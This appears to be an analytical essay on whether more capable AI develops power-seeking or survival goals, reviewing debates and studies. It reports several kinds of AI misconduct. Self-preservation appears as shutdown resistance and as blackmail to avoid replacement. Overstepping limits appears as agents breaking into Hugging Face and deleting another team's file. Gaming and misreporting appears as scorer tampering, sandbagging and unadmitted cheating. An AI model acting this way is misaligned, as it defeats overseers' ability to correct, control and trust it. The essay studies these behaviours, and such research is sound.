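The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made an evolutionary version of this argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They say that intelligence helped our ancestors gain social rank, and rank helped them have children, so we came to associate being clever with wanting to be in charge. But they compare intelligence to horns, which may help an animal dominate others without making it want to. Since natural selection didn't produce AI systems, LeCun and Zador see no reason for these systems to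 have a survival instinct or a wish to dominate.

Their best evidence is the contrast between male and female elephants, because it compares animals of the same species. They conclude that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They give no measurements to support this, but the contrast is hard to explain if intelligence alone produces the wish to dominate.

LeCun and Zador also say that people who seek positions of power are rarely the smartest. This may be true, but it doesn't show that intelligence and leadership are unrelated. If the correlation between them were 0.25, leaders would tend to be smarter than average, even though most wouldn't be the smartest in their groups.

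The argument from evolution is a good answer to the claim that intelligence automatically brings a love of power, but a weaker answer to the claim that an agent might seek power as a means to some other goal. In a public exchange with LeCun and Zador, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If a person might switch it off on the way, and it can prevent this by disabling the person first, doing so improves its chances of fetching the coffee, even if it doesn't enjoy dominating anyone.

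Suppose delivering the coffee has a utility of 1, failing has a utility of 0, and there is a 2% chance that the person will switch the robot off. Stopping the person raises the robot's expected utility from 0.98 to 1, so the robot should do it if it can do so safely and doesn't care about the person. But Zador pointed out that attacking people is risky because they may retaliate. If there were a 5% chance that the robot would be destroyed in an attack before it delivered the coffee, attacking would make its expected utility fall from 0.98 to 0.95, and it should leave the person alone.

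LeCun replied that designers would include safeguards in the robot's goals, and that the robot would have no reason to survive after delivering the coffee. He also argued that goals pursued only as means are much weaker than built-in drives; otherwise, orangutans would try to dominate one another. This last argument is unconvincing because an orangutan that feeds alone on scattered fruit would gain little from having followers. Even if animals do seek power as a means, we wouldn't expect it to want them. Better evidence would be an intelligent animal that knew it could easily get something it wanted by controlling others, but didn't try.

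### Evidence from evolved minds

An intelligent female orangutan that shows no interest in rank disproves the claim that every intelligent agent must want to dominate. Animals and people are less useful for judging what most intelligent agents would want, because species such as humans and chimpanzees may both care about rank only because they have common ancestors.

Octopuses are a more useful comparison, because their large brains evolved separately from ours. But natural selection still shaped them to find food and reproduce. Boudry and Friederich compare humans with gorillas and point out that an AI need not share the motives natural selection gave both species, though competition among AI systems might produce similar ones.

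People and animals may also cover only a small part of the possible range of intelligence. A link between intelligence and the desire for power could be strong across the whole range but hard to detect within that part, as with the lawyers who all had excellent grades. Conversely, a link among people might not hold for minds that were much more intelligent or had a different origin.

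## Do AI systems acquire such goals as they become more capable?

AI systems are a useful test because natural selection didn't produce them and developers can build many versions of them. If intelligence brings characteristic goals, such as survival or control, more capable systems should show those goals more strongly, whoever developed them and whatever instructions they receive.

One striking act can't settle the question. Suppose an AI agent that is supposed to be writing a report takes control of ten extra computers. It might want control for its own sake, but there are at least four other explanations. Its instructions may have told it to gather computing power. Its training may have rewarded agents that did so. It may be imitating the many stories in which AIs take over computers. Or the report may need a long calculation that will finish sooner on more machines. Researchers can try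 to separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time:

| Explanation | When the behaviour should become rarer |
|---|---|
| An assigned goal | The instructions change |
| A habit from training | The developer stops rewarding it |
| Imitation of text | The situation no longer resembles the stories or examples |
| A means to the task | Extra power no longer helps with the task |
| A characteristic goal | The agent becomes less capable |

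Neither Vending-Bench nor the power-seeking theorems can separate them, because Vending-Bench tells every model to make money and the theorems average over shuffled goals.

### What models say they want

The simplest way to look for goals in a language model is to ask it questions. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues had language models write large sets of questions about what an AI would want or do. Larger models more often gave answers that favoured acquiring resources and protecting their goals. Training on human ratings also made models express a stronger desire to avoid shutdown. This may be because that training rewards answers that sound helpful, and a model can't help anyone after it has been shut down. The models were only answering questions, so their replies may reveal little about how they would act.

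Later researchers have mapped models' preferences over hundreds of outcomes and watched what agents do when they can act. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of these events, accepting only "A" or "B" as an answer, and presented each pair in both orders.

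From the answers, they estimated each model's utility for every outcome. Because a model may answer the same question differently each time, they treated the utility of outcome x as a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable is less than z. Suppose three outcomes have means of 1, 0 and −1, and each has a variance of 0.5. The model should choose the first over the second 84% of the time, the second over the third 84% of the time, and the first over the third 98% of the time. If it chose the first over the third only half the time, the formula would fit badly. A good fit across hundreds of outcomes suggests that the model's choices follow a single ranking.

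Mazeika and colleagues measured models' capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and found that the fit improved as models became more capable. Less capable models more often had circular preferences, preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. The largest models did this in fewer than 1% of the sets of three options that the researchers sampled. When the largest models could answer freely, for example when asked which painting they would save from a burning museum, they named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time.

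But consistent preferences can serve any goal. Ana, who saves for a house, and Ben, who loves money, could both have consistent preferences. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also scored how much power each outcome would give an AI, and measured how strongly these scores correlated with the models' utilities. For power gained without force, the correlation was moderately high but did not rise or fall with capability. For power gained by force, the correlation fell as capability rose. Larger models generally preferred outcomes that gave an AI less of this power, though a few capable models did not.

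This is close to a direct test of whether intelligence brings a desire for power, and it gives the claim little support. Even the moderate correlation doesn't show that models want power for its own sake. For example, a large research budget would give a model power, but the model might want it for the research.

They also found that larger models were more opposed to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. This result fits the claim better, since Bostrom's argument implies that agents will protect their goals as a means of achieving them. But people also write about not wanting to lose their values, so a model could have learned this answer from their writing. Mazeika and colleagues say the result does not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

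### Shared values and steadier answers

Mazeika and colleagues also found that models' utilities became more alike as capability rose. They attribute this to developers training large models on much of the same text, and the particular values they found support that explanation over final convergence. Most models held similar positions on American policies, which the researchers note is consistent with earlier reports of a left-leaning bias. OpenAI's GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Greater intelligence alone seems unlikely to lead to that exchange rate between lives.

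Some of the growing similarity could also come from models answering more consistently. Suppose two models' real preferences correlate at ρ, but their measured utilities also contain random noise. If r₁ and r₂ are the shares of the variation in those utilities that come from real preferences, the measured correlation will be about ρ√(r₁r₂). With a real correlation of 0.8, two inconsistent models with shares of 0.3 would have a measured correlation of 0.24, while two consistent models with shares of 0.9 would have one of 0.72. The consistent models would look three times as similar, although their values were no more alike. Larger models did answer more consistently, so this effect probably explains some of the trend, but we don't know how much.

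Critics have also questioned the forced choice between A and B. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that small changes in how researchers present a question can greatly change the values models appear to hold. When they had models compare lives from different countries, the apparent ranking depended heavily on whether the models could give a neutral answer. A person forced to choose which of two strangers to save may pick one without thinking that stranger's life is worth more.

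Averaging over both orders of the options also has a drawback. A model that always answers "A" will choose each outcome half the time, so it will look indifferent between them even if its answers have nothing to do with the outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues have some evidence that larger models do more than answer by position. They could predict a model's utilities from its internal activity while it read about each outcome, and could do so more accurately for larger models. This suggests that the models represent something like a ranking internally, but not that they would act on it if given real power.

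### Food, poison and the off switch

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes an experiment in which eight language models controlled agents on a simulated grid. Standing still used 1 unit of energy per step, moving used 2 and reproducing took 150. Agents died when they ran out of energy. The instructions described the world and the possible actions but did not tell the agents to survive.

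The agents gathered energy, and when it was plentiful they shared it and reproduced. When it was very scarce, agents running on GPT-4o and two Gemini models killed others for their energy, with attack rates above 80% in some cases. In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a lethal poison zone. Many turned back, and the share that followed the instruction fell from 100% to as little as 33%.

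These agents behaved as if they wanted to live, although nobody had told them to. But a world with energy, attacks and death closely resembles a video game, and people who write about games usually describe players trying to stay alive, so the agents may have been imitating what they had read. An agent that dies in the poison also can't bring back the treasure, so turning back may be a reasonable response to the task. A fairer test of a survival instinct would use a world that didn't resemble a game and let the agent finish its task by dying.

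Experiments on shutdown come closer to this. In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 model interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown, it interfered in 7 of 100.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the models had received conflicting orders to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, without being told which mattered more. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. This suggests that the models had interfered with the shutdown in order to finish the problems.

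Palisade's researchers answered with further experiments in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with shutdown despite explicit instructions not to, so ambiguity can't explain every case. One model did so in up to 97% of runs under some conditions. But the rates depended on how clear and emphatic the instruction was, and on whether the prompt suggested that the model's survival was at stake.

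Models also obeyed less often when the instruction appeared in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing instructions. A simple desire to stay switched on wouldn't explain this difference. A more revealing test would announce the shutdown only after the model had finished every problem. If the model still resisted, it could not be doing so to complete its task.

### The Hugging Face break-in

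In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. The break-in looks like power-seeking, but the agents left detailed records of their reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, drew on about 1,300 of these records for its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

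About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to message one another, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given an impossible task by mistake. Since they couldn't pass honestly, they tried to fool the automated scorer. METR concludes that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

The agents already had a way to work out the answers. They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them, so they did not submit them, but OpenAI had not set up such a check. According to METR, the agents could have earned a perfect score without attacking anyone. Knowing there was no check would have removed their main reason for the attack, but it would not have done so if they had wanted access to other computers for its own sake.

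One agent assigned work to hundreds of others and sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. It hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to its own task. When other agents found no evidence of a connection, it seemed to lose interest, although its record ends soon afterwards and METR can't be sure why. An agent that valued control for its own sake would have had a reason to continue.

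Survival doesn't seem to have been the agents' ultimate goal either. Some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, and several crashed or ended their own runs while giving the others useful information. They were all copies of a few related models, so an agent might regard the success of other copies as its own. Bostrom noted that a program with copies may have little reason to protect any one of them. METR also found that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers", and that they joined the attack even though they recognised it as unethical.

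The 700 attackers are weaker evidence of such agents' goals than 700 independent cases would be, because they ran on similar models and read one another's messages. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests, and METR studied only those that took part in the messaging. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

Reading other agents' messages can greatly change how an agent behaves. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on new problems where they could see no teammates' work, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Both groups had the same abilities, so capability can't explain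 the difference.

### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

If capability determined how far agents would go to get a good score, equally capable models should cheat about equally often. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, compares 20 models on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries that the agent should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using, without reporting it.

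The table gives the share of runs in which each of eight of the models cheated. Gray Swan's main page lists some of these figures, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports the rest.

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
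| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models in the world, yet it cheated least. Faisal notes that OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models with the lowest rates, which suggests that a developer's methods matter a great deal. If capability alone determined a model's goal, the rates would not follow this pattern.

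The spread in cheating rates is weaker evidence about each model's goals, because the rates also depend on skill. Suppose one model can complete 98% of its tasks honestly and another only 20%, and each cheats on half of the tasks it can't complete. The first will cheat on 1% of all tasks and the second on 40%, although both have the same tendency to cheat when stuck. To compare this tendency, researchers would have to give both models tasks that neither could complete honestly.

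Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear relationship between cheating and capability in its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and GPT-5.4's cheating rate at 14.1%. AISI thinks that a model's training substantially affects how much it cheats.

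Newer models can also behave worse than older ones from the same company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra attacked forbidden targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, and all the targets were simulated. OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. AISI and Gray Swan measured different things, so their results don't show that OpenAI fixed the problem. Citing only one result could make it look as if misbehaviour always rises, or always falls, with capability.

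Instructions make a large difference too. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, with and without warnings against cheating. The strictest warning reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and warnings made four models cheat more.

A model that keeps cheating despite clear warnings may be acting out of habit rather than from a deep-seated goal. A developer who rewards a model whenever its work passes an automatic check also rewards any cheating that passes. According to InternetUA, research by Anthropic in August 2026 found that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. An undesirable tendency that doesn't come from intelligence itself can therefore still spread well beyond the tasks that produced it.

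### Models that think about their own training

Some models appear to consider how their present actions will affect their future goals. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes this in a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Højmark and Newman work for Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. While reading records of ordinary tests, they noticed that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that a bad action might earn a reward and so make similar actions more likely later. Nobody had prompted it to think about training or future models.

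This resembles the goal preservation that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to protect goals that it treated as the ones its developers intended. Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to protect them, by behaving well until training ended. Such reasoning is useful for preserving almost any goal, as we would expect if goal preservation is an instrumental goal.

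Højmark and Newman's best guess is that GLM-5.3 learned this kind of reasoning from training that rewarded success and had already led it to think at length about rewards and grading. OpenAI has seen similar reasoning in its own models, and found it hard to tell whether the models thought they were in training or taking a test. A model may also recognise a test but misjudge what the testers want. For example, it might obey a dangerous instruction because it thinks the test rewards obedience, when refusing would have scored higher.

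This makes both good and bad behaviour in tests hard to interpret. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company that planned to replace it, and gave it the chance to blackmail an executive. It did so in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. The researchers didn't control which it believed, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap. Even so, models that behave well in tests may behave worse when they think the consequences are real.

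A model's account of its motives isn't reliable either. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models didn't consistently admit to them, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. METR's conclusions about the Hugging Face agents rest partly on the agents' written reasoning, but also on their messages and actions.

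Assigned goals still strongly influence capable models. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that the goals in GPT-5's instructions affected how likely it was to deceive. In some tests, the model deliberately performed badly so that nobody would remove abilities it needed for a long-term goal. It deceived less often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model.

### Capability without the training

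Nobody has yet observed how greater capability alone affects an AI system's goals. Language models could pick up human ambitions, fears of death and ideas about robots from their training text. Developers then train them to behave like a particular character, usually a helpful and modest assistant. An assistant's claim that it has no interest in power may be as much a product of training as a claim that it fears being switched off.

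This training could also hide a real trend. Suppose each new generation of models would seek unnecessary power in 5 percentage points more of its tasks, but better safety training removed the increase each time. The released models would then show no trend. The flat results from AISI, and from Mazeika and colleagues on non-coercive power, therefore reflect the combined effect of capability and training. They count against the claim that capability brings a desire for power regardless of training, but not against the claim that capability increases that desire unless training counteracts it.

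A better experiment would train models of several sizes in the same way and test them before and after safety training. It would repeat this with different training text, including some without stories about ambitious machines. The tests would offer the models money, computers or control that wouldn't help with their tasks, and give no sign that anyone was watching. If larger models took more of what they didn't need in every version of the experiment, that would be strong evidence of a characteristic goal.
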